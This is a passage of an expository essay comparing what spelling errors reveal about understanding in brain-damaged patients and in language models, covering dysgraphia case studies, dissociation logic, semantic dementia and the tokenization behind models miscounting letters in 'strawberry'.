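# What spelling errors reveal about conceptual understanding, in people and in language models

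## Spelling, meaning and the inference from one to the other

Spelling a word means producing its letters in their conventional order. This draws on orthographic knowledge, the knowledge of what those letters and their order are. Conceptual understanding, which seems to be different, is used here to mean the ability to define, recognise, classify and reason with a concept. Someone who understands "yacht" can say what a yacht is, point to one in a harbour, class it with boats rather than cars, and work out that it is no use in a desert.

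People often treat bad spelling as a sign of poor understanding. *Spelling Profile Assessment (SPA)* (Niolaki, Purser and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new spelling test for English primary schools, cites research in which recruiters were more likely to reject applicants who spelled badly. It adds that poor spellers may seem less conscientious and less able. When people make this inference about a single word, they assume that someone who cannot spell it does not really understand it.

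Since August 2024 people have drawn a similar conclusion about language models, the programs that generate text piece by piece for chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 26 August a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the r's in "strawberry", as a warning to anyone using AI. The linguistics blog post Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected this and other examples. In one, published in the magazine *Inc*, a user spelled the word out letter by letter and counted three r's, but ChatGPT replied that there were still only two. A reader of the blog, however, got correct counts for "raspberry" and "loganberry". Other readers went straight to general conclusions, including that language models cannot represent knowledge at all.

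The argument, put bluntly, is that a model that cannot count the r's in "strawberry" understands nothing. Its clearest published form is TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (2024), which reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both answered "two". The article called the failure "indicative of a larger truth", that these systems "don't have brains".

The original question has since become much easier for language models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through intermediate steps before answering, gave the correct count in 2024, though *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) timed it at around 22 seconds. (The model's code name was Strawberry, which was a coincidence according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Willison (2024).) But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) found that recent models still made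 mistakes on small variations of the question, and the inference does not depend on this one word in any case.

### What each inference requires

Taken strictly, the inference about people depends on the premise that anyone who understands a word can spell it. This is false, since children talk sensibly about boats and dogs for years before they can write, and many languages have had fluent speakers but no writing system.

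A weaker version is harder to dismiss. A misspelling is evidence against understanding if people who lack the meaning make it more often than people who have the meaning. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio between the two rates, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

P(no understanding | error) / P(understanding | error) = [P(error | no understanding) / P(error | understanding)] × [P(no understanding) / P(understanding)]

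Suppose 80% of people who don't know what a yacht is misspell the word, compared with 20% of people who do know. A misspelling then makes the odds that the writer doesn't know the meaning four times as high. If both groups misspell it half the time, a misspelling leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence of whether the writer knows the meaning, however bad it looks.

The ratio therefore depends on how people produce spellings. If a speller has to use a word's meaning to retrieve its letters, losing the meaning will cause errors and raise the ratio. Other causes of error, such as never having learned the spelling or losing track halfway through, lower the ratio because they also affect people who understand the word. The ratio can also exceed one without any causal link between meaning and spelling. People who seldom read tend to know fewer meanings and fewer spellings, so their errors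 are mainly evidence of how much they read.

The inference about models asks for more, since it moves from one letter in one word to understanding in general. It needs two premises:

1. A system that understood the word "strawberry" would be able to report its letters from the input it receives.
2. Whatever is missing when the system fails on letters is also missing when it deals with fruit, arithmetic or contract law.

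Premise 1 is tempting because a human reader can see all ten letters and only needs to count. If a literate adult kept answering "two", an onlooker might reasonably wonder whether he knew what a letter was. Whether a model is in the same position depends on what it receives in place of the printed word.

Premise 2 plays little part in the scholarly debate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand language, but it traces the sceptical case to arguments that have nothing to do with spelling. One is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating the characters. Another is Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem, in which a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a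 Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Either argument would apply just as well to a model that counted every letter correctly. Someone persuaded by Searle or Harnad therefore doesn't need the strawberry example to doubt that models understand language, but premise 2 still needs a supporting argument if it is to convince anyone else.

### How a person spells a dictated word

Much of the research on spelling uses dictation, where an examiner says a word and the participant writes it down. *Brain volumes as predictors of tDCS effects in primary progressive aphasia* (de Aguiar, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual account of what happens between hearing the word and writing it.

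A listener who hears "yacht" recognises the string of sounds as a familiar word and retrieves its meaning. That meaning belongs to semantic memory, a person's store of knowledge about words, objects and facts. Semantic memory includes knowing that yachts have sails, but not remembering a particular trip on one. The two kinds of memory separate in semantic dementia, a degenerative disease of the front of the temporal lobes that erodes semantic memory first. Patients in *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* did badly on word comprehension and non-verbal tests of meaning, but did well on autobiographical memory and repeating words.

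The meaning of "yacht" then activates a spelling, y-a-c-h-t, that the person has learned and stored in long-term memory. Psychologists call this path the lexical route because it works with whole words.

The listener can spell "bat" the same way, or can break the word into its sounds and write the letter that usually stands for each one. This sublexical route requires neither the word's meaning nor a stored spelling, so it also works for invented words such as "gum-prid", an example from de Aguiar and colleagues. Applied to "yacht", it produces something like "yot".

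"Yacht" is an irregular word, one whose spelling nobody could work out from its sound. "Yot" is a phonologically plausible error, a misspelling that sounds right when read aloud. *Lexical neighborhood effects in pseudoword spelling* (Tainturier, Bosse and colleagues, 2013) gives the examples FONE for "phone" and KERNEL for "colonel". Both misspellings replace a rare pairing of sound and letter with a common one.

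Irregularity comes in degrees. Niolaki and colleagues place "mat" at one end of the scale and "yacht" at the other, with words like "fuss" between them, where the speller has to know a rule about doubling the final letter. They cite an analysis in which 72.3% of one-syllable English words were irregular to some degree. They also point out that "meat" and "meet" sound the same, so a speller needs the meaning to choose between them. Meaning clearly takes part in ordinary spelling here, but inferring a misunderstanding from the wrong choice is still unreliable, because a shopper who writes "meet" on a list still knows what to buy.

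Both routes send letters to the graphemic buffer, a short-term store that holds their identity and order while the person writes or types them. Feder, Polli and colleagues (2026) write in *A novel writing to dictation test to investigate lexical and sublexical processes* that damage to the buffer affects both retrieved and assembled spellings, and that its most characteristic feature is an effect of word length. Dropping a letter at this stage is an error of performance, and the writer may still know both the word and its spelling.

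The existence of the two routes is "almost undisputed", according to *Spelling impairments in Spanish dyslexic adults*, even for languages such as Spanish and Italian where sound predicts spelling well. However, Tainturier and colleagues mention researchers who reject the division and think that people spell new words entirely by analogy with words they know. Both routes can also contribute to the same spelling. Tainturier and colleagues describe a brain-damaged patient, LAT, who wrote BOUKET for "bouquet" and KNOLIGE for "knowledge". Sound-to-letter conversion would hardly produce the final *-et* or the silent *k*, and when LAT heard an invented word that ended like "bouquet" he wrote LOKAY, so he must have remembered parts of the real spellings.

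Tainturier and colleagues found the same mixing in healthy people. They dictated invented words to 29 French students. Some of these words were one sound away from a real word with an unusual ending, such as "petit" with its silent *t*. The students used the unusual ending more often for these than for invented words that resembled no real word.

A phonologically plausible error shows only that the stored spelling was not fully available when the person wrote the word. The cause might be a lost meaning, a lost spelling, a broken connection between them, or a spelling that the person never learned.

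### Whether a stored spelling can be reached without the meaning

De Aguiar and colleagues describe the lexical route as running through meaning. Tainturier and colleagues write, more cautiously, that stored spellings receive activation from the store of known word sounds "and/or" from the semantic system. Researchers have long disputed whether the activation comes from one of these sources or both.

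On one view, people can retrieve a word's stored spelling only through its meaning. *The Orthographic Ambiguity of the Arabic Graphic System* describes a model by Brenda Rapp and colleagues in which the semantic system activates stored spellings, while sound-to-letter conversion contributes at the lower level of single letters. If the model is right, a person who loses the meaning of "yacht" also loses the normal access to its spelling.

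Others have argued for a direct path from the sound of a known word to its spelling. Patterson (1986), in *Lexical but nonsemantic spelling?*, described a stroke patient, G.E., who could not speak, read aloud or write the names of objects, but could usually write dictated words correctly. Writing an object's name has to start from its meaning, so G.E. was probably spelling dictated words in some other way, and Patterson cautiously suggested a "third" routine. Hall and Riddoch (1997), in *Word Meaning Deafness*, discussed the same path in a patient who could write dictated words much better than he could understand them by ear.

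A rival explanation, the "summation hypothesis", does without the extra path. Miceli, Capasso and Caramazza (1994) defended it in *The interaction of lexical and sublexical processes in reading, writing and repetition*. It holds that meaning and sound-to-letter conversion jointly select the stored spelling. For example, a patient might retain only a vague idea that "yacht" is some sort of boat. That idea fits "ship" and "canoe" equally well, but it singles out "yacht" when sound-to-letter conversion also supplies a *y* at the front and a *t* at the end. The hypothesis predicts that people will write a word related in meaning to the one they heard only if both sources are damaged. The Italian patient E.C.A. fitted the prediction. Both sources were damaged for writing, and E.C.A. made such errors there, but made none in reading aloud, for which letter-to-sound conversion was largely intact.

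Evidence from healthy adults shows that meaning plays some part in spelling, but not that it is necessary. *Individual differences in adult handwritten spelling-to-dictation* reports an experiment on how long people take to begin writing a dictated word. The combined effect of a word's frequency and the predictability of its spelling was greatest for words that are hard to picture, which suggests that being able to picture what a word means helps people spell it.

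The dispute affects what a misspelling can show about meaning. If meaning is the only way to a stored spelling, then an adult's change from writing "yacht" to writing "yot" is ambiguous evidence that the adult may be losing the word's meaning. If there is also a direct path, someone could lose the meaning entirely and still spell the word correctly. The summation hypothesis falls between these, since some remaining meaning may be enough for a correct spelling, and errors should appear only once too little is left. None of the accounts supports a general inference from spelling to meaning, because on all of them damage confined to the stored spellings would produce "yot" in a person who knows exactly what a yacht is.

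### Dissociations, and how to test understanding without spelling

To decide between these accounts, researchers look for dissociations between spelling and meaning. A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired and another is spared. *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing* (Shelton and Caramazza, 1999) reviews many dissociations. One patient, H.W., got 67% of items right when reading aloud and naming pictures in speech, and 100% when writing. Alone, this is weak evidence for separate systems, because speaking might be the harder task and so the first affected by any damage.

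S.J.D., another patient, showed the opposite pattern, with 82% correct in writing and 99% in speech. Together the two cases form a double dissociation, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain both. Feder and colleagues describe another double dissociation within spelling. Patients with surface dysgraphia, which also occurs in dementia, apply sound-to-letter rules correctly but misspell irregular words. Patients with phonological dysgraphia can write words they have learned, including irregular ones, but cannot write invented words.

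Two abilities that always decline together may be a single ability, or they may be separate abilities that depend on neighbouring parts of the brain. Shelton and Caramazza note that damage can impair one component alone only if that component occupies separable brain tissue.

A claim that a patient has lost spelling but kept meaning also depends on a good test of meaning that requires no writing. In word–picture matching, the patient hears a word and points to the right picture among several. Examiners also ask for spoken definitions. In association tests, the patient picks the things that belong together. Shelton and Caramazza describe one where the choices are a light switch, a light bulb and a traffic light. Sorting tests work at several levels of detail. The patients in *Preservation of Person-Specific Semantic Knowledge in Semantic Dementia* had to sort 64 words, and the matching pictures,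 into broad groups such as animals, then into narrower ones such as wild and domestic.

Easy tests of comprehension miss partial losses. Shelton and Caramazza describe D.H.Y., who could name only 2 of 47 objects by sight but did very well on simple tests of whether she understood what she saw, the sort that a patient can pass by telling animals from plants. When the questions depended on finer differences, such as which of the pictured animals are edible, her scores fell to between 50% and 88%. She performed normally when asked the same questions without pictures. A report of "intact comprehension" should be given less weight if it rests on an easy test or on one form of input.

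### What a language model receives

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains that the usual method builds a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens based on their frequency. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes this as a compromise between whole words and single characters. A vocabulary of whole words has no entries for new words. Single characters can spell any word, but Rabe and colleagues point out that they make the text much longer, so processing it takes more computation. Common words therefore tend to stay whole and rarer ones get split. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and Rabe and colleagues show that the split changes with capital letters or a preceding punctuation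 mark.

Each token has an identifying number, and the model receives only these numbers. For "strawberry" in GPT-4's vocabulary they are 496, 675 and 15717. The number 15717 doesn't indicate that its token has five letters, two of them r's. The model uses a table to match each number to an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts these lists according to the contexts in which each token occurs. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "democracy", in Barolo's example. Embeddings capture a good deal about how people use a word but leave out its letters.

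This makes Premise 1 look much weaker. A model faced with the strawberry question is closer to a person taking dictation than to a person reading, and in one respect its task is harder. A person can work out the letters of "bat" from its sound, but a model can't work out a token's letters from its number, so it has to learn each token's spelling separately, as people do with "yacht". It may also have to learn the same spelling many times. Rabe and colleagues count eleven versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary.

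Language models can learn spellings from their training text, even though their input does not contain the individual letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* demonstrates this with ChatGPT models that had been answering "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The same models answered "three" when asked to list the word's letters in order and then count the r's in the list. Some explanations of the miscounting therefore go too far. For example, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch (2024) that a model has a single encoding for "the" and does not know about the T, the H and the E.

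## Case reports of brain damage: spelling lost with meaning kept, and the reverse

After a stroke or other brain injury, people sometimes lose one stage of spelling but keep the others. Researchers can then test what they still understand. Most of the evidence comes from reports on single patients who wrote long lists of dictated words. These lists typically include both irregular and invented words, because the kind of word a patient misspells indicates which spelling route has failed.

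### Misspelling words that the patient understands

In 1981 Beauvois and Dérouesné described a French patient, RG, with what they called lexical agraphia, which many researchers now call surface dysgraphia. In *Aspects of the spelling process*, Goodman and Caramazza (1986) reported a similar patient, who could spell invented words normally but had severe difficulty with real ones, both on paper and aloud. Most of the errors sounded right, such as "courress" for "chorus". They traced the problem to the store of learned spellings.

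The same patient produced "none" for "nun", although the test defined the word as a woman devoted to religious life. Converting sounds to letters alone would probably have produced the correct spelling, so the patient seems to have retrieved the stored spelling of a different word with the same sound. A patient who knew what a nun was could still make this error if damage had weakened the stored spelling of "nun", because "none" is a much more common word. The error therefore doesn't establish that the patient misunderstood the definition.

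*Acquired dysgraphia in adults following right or left-hemisphere stroke* (Rodrigues, Fontoura and Salles, 2014) reports the surface pattern in two of the six Brazilian patients examined in detail. One had damage towards the back of the left hemisphere. The other had a haemorrhage in the right frontal lobe, which is unusual because the left hemisphere handles language in most right-handed people. Both women had only four years of schooling, so they may never have learned some of the spellings, although the researchers compared them with healthy adults of similar education.

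Rodrigues and colleagues also checked comprehension with a short form of the Token Test, in which a person follows spoken instructions about coloured shapes. Passing is good evidence against a general loss of understanding, but it doesn't establish that the person knows the meaning of each word they misspelled.

Surface dysgraphia seems to be rare among people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. *Common predictors of spoken and written language performance in aphasia* reports it in only 3% of the people assessed. Another 30% spelled fewer than three in ten real words correctly, and 51% had phonological dysgraphia, a difficulty spelling invented words.

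Shallice described phonological dysgraphia in 1981 in a patient called PR. Goodall gives scores for two more patients, AM and AN, in a doctoral thesis. AM wrote 173 of 254 dictated real words correctly, but only 8 of the 60 invented words that he attempted. AN wrote 125 of the same 254 real words correctly, and 7 of 114 invented ones. Neither patient had special trouble with irregular spellings. AN, for example, got 16 of 39 regular words and 16 of 39 irregular words right, as expected of someone who retrieves whole spellings rather than building them from sounds.

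A patient might also fail to spell invented words because they forget the sounds before writing them down. To check this, Goodall dictated ten invented words and asked the patients to repeat each one after trying to write it. AM wrote two acceptably and AN wrote none, but both could repeat all ten. They had heard and remembered the words but could not turn the sounds into letters.

Both patients appeared to understand ordinary words. AM gave a suitable association for all fifteen concrete nouns in one test, including "What went wrong in my head!" for "blood". That test is easy, and the best evidence comes from an experiment in which AN wrote the names of thirty animals. She wrote 15 correctly after seeing a picture, 17 from dictation and 23 after seeing the printed name for one second. Her errors included "teger" for "tiger", "camle" for "camel" and "elapa" for "elephant". She could not write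 "kangaroo" at all from the picture or from dictation, but when she saw the picture she mentioned Australia and "Waltzing Matilda", and said "boing, boing".

In most case reports, the evidence of comprehension and the spelling errors come from different words, but AN showed that she knew what a kangaroo was as she failed to write its name. Her knowledge of grammatical words is harder to judge. She wrote 29 of 60 words like "while" and "them" correctly, compared with 49 of 60 content words, and she also had trouble explaining what the grammatical words meant. That may reflect a real weakness, though most people would struggle to say what "them" brings to mind.

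### Errors in holding and writing the letters

Damage to the graphemic buffer, the short-term store that holds letters during writing, produces a different kind of error. Caramazza, Miceli and colleagues (1987), in *The role of the Graphemic Buffer in spelling*, attributed their patient LB's errors to this stage by ruling out the others. LB had similar difficulty writing words and spelling them aloud, so his errors did not come from moving the pen. He also had similar difficulty when spelling dictated words, naming pictures and copying words after a delay, so the errors did not come from hearing or seeing the material.

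LB's errors also had virtually the same distribution in familiar words and invented ones. An invented word has no meaning to lose, so if a patient drops and swaps letters in invented words exactly as in real ones, a loss of meaning can't be the common cause. *Acquired dysgraphia with selective damage to the graphemic buffer* (Cantagallo and Bonazzi, 1996) describes a patient who mainly deleted and substituted letters, in real and invented words alike. The Italian patient in *Cognitive analysis of a case of pure dysgraphia*, by Miceli, Silveri and Caramazza, also made the same kinds of error in both, and did no better on common words than on rare ones.

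Some errors arise later still, when the writer forms the letters. *Multiple Levels of Letter Representation in Written Spelling* (de Partz, Lochy and Pillon, 2006) describes a patient, AD, who made letter errors at similar rates in handwriting, typing and spelling aloud. When typing or spelling aloud, AD often left letters out, but in handwriting AD tended to substitute a letter that appeared nowhere else in the word. The researchers concluded that AD had two separate problems, one in the buffer and one in producing the strokes of each letter. A teacher marking AD's handwriting would have seen only wrong letters and could not have told the two problems apart.

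### Spelling words that the patient does not understand

A patient who can spell words without understanding them would show that there is a direct path from a word's sound to its stored spelling. Hall and Riddoch's patient, KW, had "word meaning deafness". He could tell speech sounds apart, repeat words and distinguish real words from invented ones, but he often could not understand the words he heard. The proposed explanation is that damage has cut the connection between a word's sound and its meaning. KW wrote both regular and irregular words considerably better than he understood them. If people could reach a stored spelling only through the word's meaning, he should have written something like "yot" whenever he failed to understand "yacht".

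KW had not lost the concepts, though, because he still understood written words fairly well, and he might understand a word on paper that he could not understand by ear. His case therefore provides little evidence about whether someone could forget what a yacht is and still spell the word, a question researchers have studied mainly in semantic dementia. The case is also disputable as evidence for the direct path, because KW's understanding of speech was impaired rather than absent. On the summation hypothesis, a faint idea of the meaning, combined with some of the sounds, could be enough to select the right spelling.

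Patterson's patient G.E., who could write dictated words but not the names of objects, raises the same difficulty. Goodall points out that meaning and sound-to-letter conversion both contributed something to G.E.'s writing. Patterson did not rule out that the two might together explain his success, even if neither could alone. Shallice also suggested that G.E. may have written invented words badly because he could not hold unfamiliar sounds in memory. Goodall ruled this out for AM and AN by asking them to repeat the words, but G.E. could not be tested this way because he could not repeat anything.

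In *Linguistic Semantic Agraphia*, Roeltgen, Rothi and Heilman (1986) asked five patients to write words that sound like other words, such as "doe" and "dough", and gave a sentence to make clear which one they meant. The patients often wrote the wrong word, but they spelled it as accurately as the right one, even when its spelling was irregular. The *-ough* in "dough" can't be worked out from its sound. Roeltgen and colleagues concluded that the patients had retrieved stored spellings without using the words' meanings, a condition known as semantic agraphia.

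These patients could also have reached the wrong spelling through meaning. Healthy people sometimes write "scene" when they mean "seen", and Goodall notes that the wrong word's meaning may have come to mind along with its spelling. Similarly, a patient who heard a sentence about a deer might have briefly thought of bread and so written "dough" instead of "doe". The patient would then have misunderstood the sentence or lost track of it, but would still have used meaning to spell.

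Goodall avoided this problem by using invented words that had no meaning. AM and AN practised reading fifteen of them, such as "bood", "pild" and "gome", from cards. AM read four correctly on the first trial and fourteen on the fortieth. When Goodall later asked what the words brought to mind, AM described one as "a word I can say", and AN said of "gome", "It doesn't mean a thing."

The practice had not repaired their ability to convert between letters and sounds. AN read all five of a set of trained words but only one of five made by rearranging their letters, such as "stob" from "bost". AM read 12 of 13 trained words but only 2 of 13 rearranged ones. Yet both patients could write the trained words, which they had never written before, to dictation fluently and at the first attempt. Further tests showed that seeing a word repeatedly was enough for them to learn to write it, even if they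 had not learned to read it aloud.

This is better evidence for the direct path than the homophone errors are. The trained words had no meaning to combine with the sounds, and the patients' sound-to-letter conversion was too poor to produce the spellings by itself. AM and AN may have had private associations that they could not express, although both readily gave associations for concrete nouns. AN had also learned other invented words with meanings she made up herself, such as a "heaf", which was for crushing bananas. She learned to read these words significantly faster, so meaning probably helps people learn a written word, even though they can learn one without it.

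### Deep dysgraphia, where the error itself carries meaning

Some patients hear a word and write a different one with a related meaning. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study, a woman with left frontal and temporal damage wrote the word for "birds" when she heard the word for "wing". *Cerebellar tDCS*, a report on treatment after a stroke, describes a mute patient, SMY, who wrote "house" for "garage". Researchers call this deep dysgraphia when the patient also cannot write invented words.

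Neither "birds" nor "house" sounds like the intended word, so a mistake in converting sounds to letters can't explain either error. The writer must have got from the dictated word to something close to its meaning, and from there to the wrong spelling. These errors are therefore evidence that the writer understood something, even though anyone marking the test would probably consider them worse than "yot", which a person could write with no idea what a yacht is.

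How much the writer understood is less certain. A woman who writes "birds" for "wing" might know exactly what a wing is but have unreliable connections from meanings to spellings, or she might remember only that the word has something to do with birds. Word–picture matching could distinguish these cases if the other pictures were closely related to the wing, such as a beak, a feather and a bird.

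Raman and Weekes (2006), in *Deep Dysgraphia in Turkish*, studied a patient, BRB, who wrote in both Turkish and English. Turkish letters and sounds correspond one to one, so a speaker with working sound-to-letter conversion could spell any dictated word correctly without using its meaning or stored spelling. BRB had completely lost this conversion ability and could not write invented words. He made semantic errors in Turkish, and a word's grammatical class and how easy it is to picture also affected his writing. Raman and Weekes found a similar pattern in English and concluded that the damage was to connections between meanings and spellings that the two languages share.

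BRB's semantic errors also fit the summation hypothesis, since he too had lost the ability to convert sounds to letters. Rodrigues and colleagues cite a proposal that phonological and deep dysgraphia are milder and more severe points on the same scale. Their patient who wrote "birds" had suffered her stroke almost six years earlier, and they suggest she may have been recovering from deep dysgraphia. She made fewer semantic errors than such patients usually do, perhaps because she had regained some of her ability to use sounds.

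Semantic errors in writing show that a patient can get from meaning to spelling, but not whether the patient has to go through the spoken word first. In 1874 the neurologist Carl Wernicke argued that nobody could write from a concept without first calling up the sound of the word. *The Autonomy of Lexical Orthography* (Rapp, Benzing and Caramazza, 1997) contradicts this view with a patient who often could not say the correct name of an object but could still write it. To write the name he must have recognised the object and retrieved the right spelling, even while he was saying the wrong word. An examiner who relied on his speech would have underestimated what he knew, just as one who relied on AN's spelling would have underestimated her knowledge of kangaroos.

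The table shows how much evidence each kind of error provides about meaning. One patient can make several kinds of error. SMY wrote "pian" for "piano" and "house" for "garage", and became much less accurate as words got longer.

| Error | Likely damaged step | What it indicates about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelling that sounds right ("courress" for "chorus") | Stored spellings, or access to them | Little by itself, since the writer may understand the word fully |
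| A word that sounds the same ("none" for "nun") | Stored spellings, or the use of meaning to choose between them | Meaning did not settle the choice, but the writer may still know it |
| Invented words wrong, familiar words mostly right | Sound-to-letter conversion | Nothing, because invented words have no meaning |
| Missing, swapped or substituted letters ("pian" for "piano") | Often the graphemic buffer | Nothing, if the same errors occur in invented words |
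| A word with a related meaning ("birds" for "wing") | Connections from meaning to spelling, with sound-to-letter conversion also damaged | The writer reached at least part of the meaning |
| Malformed or mirror-image letters | Production of handwriting | Nothing |

### What a double dissociation can establish

AN understood words that she could not write. KW wrote words that he could not understand by ear, although he understood written words. The two cases therefore suggest a double dissociation between spelling a spoken word and understanding a spoken word, rather than between spelling and meaning in general. Even that conclusion depends on how one infers the workings of the mind from two patients' scores.

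Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that researchers are inferring the best explanation rather than deducing a conclusion. If spelling and comprehension depend on different components, damage to one or the other easily explains both patients, but researchers still have to compare this with other possible explanations. They also have to assume that brain damage removes components without creating new ones, and that healthy people's minds are organised in the same way. Otherwise a patient's errors might show only how that person's mind worked after the injury.

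Davies draws on Shallice to explain one way a single system can look like two. Suppose that spelling and comprehension depend on the same resource, and that spelling suffers early while comprehension holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses. A mildly damaged patient might score 60% on spelling and 95% on comprehension, and a severely damaged one 40% on spelling and 10% on comprehension. The first patient does better at comprehension than at spelling, and the second does the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, even though the first patient has only lost less of the same resource and outscores the second on both tests.

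Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each test. The argument for separate components is much stronger if the first patient spells significantly worse than the second but understands significantly better. This is hard to establish from published cases because researchers use different word lists and comprehension tests. For example, AN's score of 15 out of 30 for naming animals in writing can't be compared directly with KW's results.

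Dunn and Kirsner (2003) asked *What can we infer from double dissociations?* in an editorial for the journal *Cortex*. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, set out the framework that Dunn and Kirsner had developed in 1988 and identified the assumptions it needs. Suppose that a single process, working with efficiency *p*, determines the scores on two tasks:

t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p)

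If neither score ever falls as *p* increases, the patient with the higher *p* can't do worse on either task. Finding one patient better at spelling and the other better at comprehension would then rule out a single process. But if one of the scores might fall as *p* increases, a single process could produce this result. Researchers would then need a "reversed association", in which the two scores move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. That rules out a single process as long as each score moves in only one direction as *p* increases.

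For spelling and comprehension, the stronger assumption seems reasonable, since hardly anyone would expect a patient to spell better because damage had reduced a resource that spelling needs. But ruling out a single process does not show that there are two independent ones. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example in which a second process depends entirely on the first, with p₂ = −p₁². If the score on one task is the sum of the two, then t₁ = p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the other score rises with p₁, the two tasks produce a reversed association even though the processes are not independent.

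Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the inference with an artificial neural network, a program of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Bullinaria (2005) describes the network in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. It learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with groups of hidden units between them, and "clean-up" units that helped turn an approximate pattern of meaning into the correct one.

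In Plaut's network, concrete words had more active features of meaning than abstract words, so they made more use of the clean-up units. When researchers removed connections between the letters and the hidden units, the network lost mainly abstract words, and when they removed connections to the clean-up units, it lost mainly concrete words. Patients have shown the same contrast in reading. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, whereas PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The network had no separate stores for the two kinds of word, and both kinds used all of its parts, so the patients' scores alone don't show that the brain stores them separately.

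Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two places where researchers damaged the network had different functions, and concrete and abstract words depended on them to different degrees. The double dissociation therefore revealed a real difference within the system, although not the one a researcher might first have guessed. By the same reasoning, AN and KW could have damage to different connections in one network that handles sounds, meanings and spellings together. That would still explain why AN could understand a word without being able to write it.

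In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria tested whether scattered damage to a single network could produce double dissociations between regular and irregular items. In networks with many hidden units, damage always affected irregular items more. The opposite result appeared only in networks so small that losing one unit could have a large effect. But when irregular items appeared twenty times as often as regular ones in training, the network learned them sooner and kept them longer. A spelling test can mislead in the same way if its irregular words are common ones like "said" and its regular words are rare.

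Models of reading built this way can therefore reproduce surface dyslexia, in which people misread irregular words, but not phonological dyslexia, in which they can read familiar words but not invented ones. Chater accepts that double dissociations aren't a general method for discovering modules, but argues that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. AM and AN had much the same difficulty with spelling that people with phonological dyslexia have with reading, so their results are probably a problem for any account in which a single undivided network turns sounds into letters.

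Another objection is that published cases may be chance extremes, reported because they are striking. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. They argued that these were the extreme ends of the ordinary variation in its performance. Plaut was also concerned that lesions of the same size could affect the same network differently, which makes any single case hard to interpret. Bullinaria points out that the best-known patients are those with the clearest dissociations. If researchers examine many people and publish the most striking cases, we should expect some by chance. Retesting a patient would not solve this, since a freak effect of one lesion could be permanent. Similar cases from different research groups help more, and Goodall counted at least thirteen reports of patients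 who wrote familiar words to dictation much better than invented ones.

These objections mainly concern whether spelling and meaning depend on separate components in everyone. They don't undermine the observations. AN could not write "kangaroo" but knew what a kangaroo was, whether her brain contained two modules or one network.

Single cases are less useful for testing the weaker inference, that a misspelling makes a lack of understanding more likely. That requires comparing error rates in people who understand a word and people who don't. Researchers usually choose patients for single-case reports because they have kept either spelling or comprehension and lost the other, so counting such reports would make dissociations look more common than they are. To estimate the two error rates, researchers need to test groups of patients whom they did not select for a dissociation.

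## Group studies of dementia: when losing a word's meaning spoils its spelling

Semantic dementia is well suited to group studies. Doctors diagnose it mainly because patients are losing the meanings of words and objects, so researchers who test the spelling of every patient they can find are not selecting people because one of these abilities is impaired and the other spared. The disease also spares much of what dictation requires, since patients can usually hear and repeat words and keep a string of digits in mind. Because the loss of meaning gets steadily worse, researchers can also retest the same people when they know less.

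### Spelling in semantic dementia

Graham, Patterson and Hodges (2000), in *The impact of semantic memory impairment on spelling*, gave dictation and reading tests to 14 patients and 24 matched healthy people. The words varied in how common they were and in how well their sound predicted their spelling. Both groups did worse on rare words and on irregular ones, but the effects were much larger in the patients. The patients had the most trouble with irregular words, and most of their errors were phonologically plausible, like "yot" for "yacht". Only patients at the very earliest stages did not have this trouble. Patients who had lost more meaning tended to spell worse, and in the seven patients followed over time, spelling, reading and semantic memory all declined.

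The pattern also appears in Portuguese. *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* reports that patients did badly when reading and writing depended on the lexical route, and attributes this to the loss of semantic memory. In *Characterization of writing in patients with the semantic variant*, Machado, Pereira and colleagues (2025) dictated real and invented words to 19 patients and 30 healthy people of similar age and schooling. The patients did worse, but both groups had the most trouble with irregular words. A patient's misspelling may therefore look just like a healthy person's, although patients misspell more often.

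Studies of diagnosed patients may somewhat overstate how often lost meaning and misspelling go together. Doctors now often call semantic dementia the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a family of diseases that begin with a gradual loss of language. Surface dyslexia or dysgraphia is one of the diagnostic criteria for the semantic variant, as *Automated analysis of written language in the three variants* points out, so doctors could overlook a patient who is losing meanings but spells well. The effect is probably small, because patients can be diagnosed without meeting this criterion.

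### The same pattern in six different tasks

A correlation between poor spelling and lost meaning doesn't show that one depends on the other, since the disease might damage both independently. Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2006), in *"Presemantic" Cognition in Semantic Dementia*, tried to separate these possibilities by also looking at other tasks that don't seem to require meaning. They argued that if lost meaning causes the misspellings, it should also cause a particular kind of error in those tasks.

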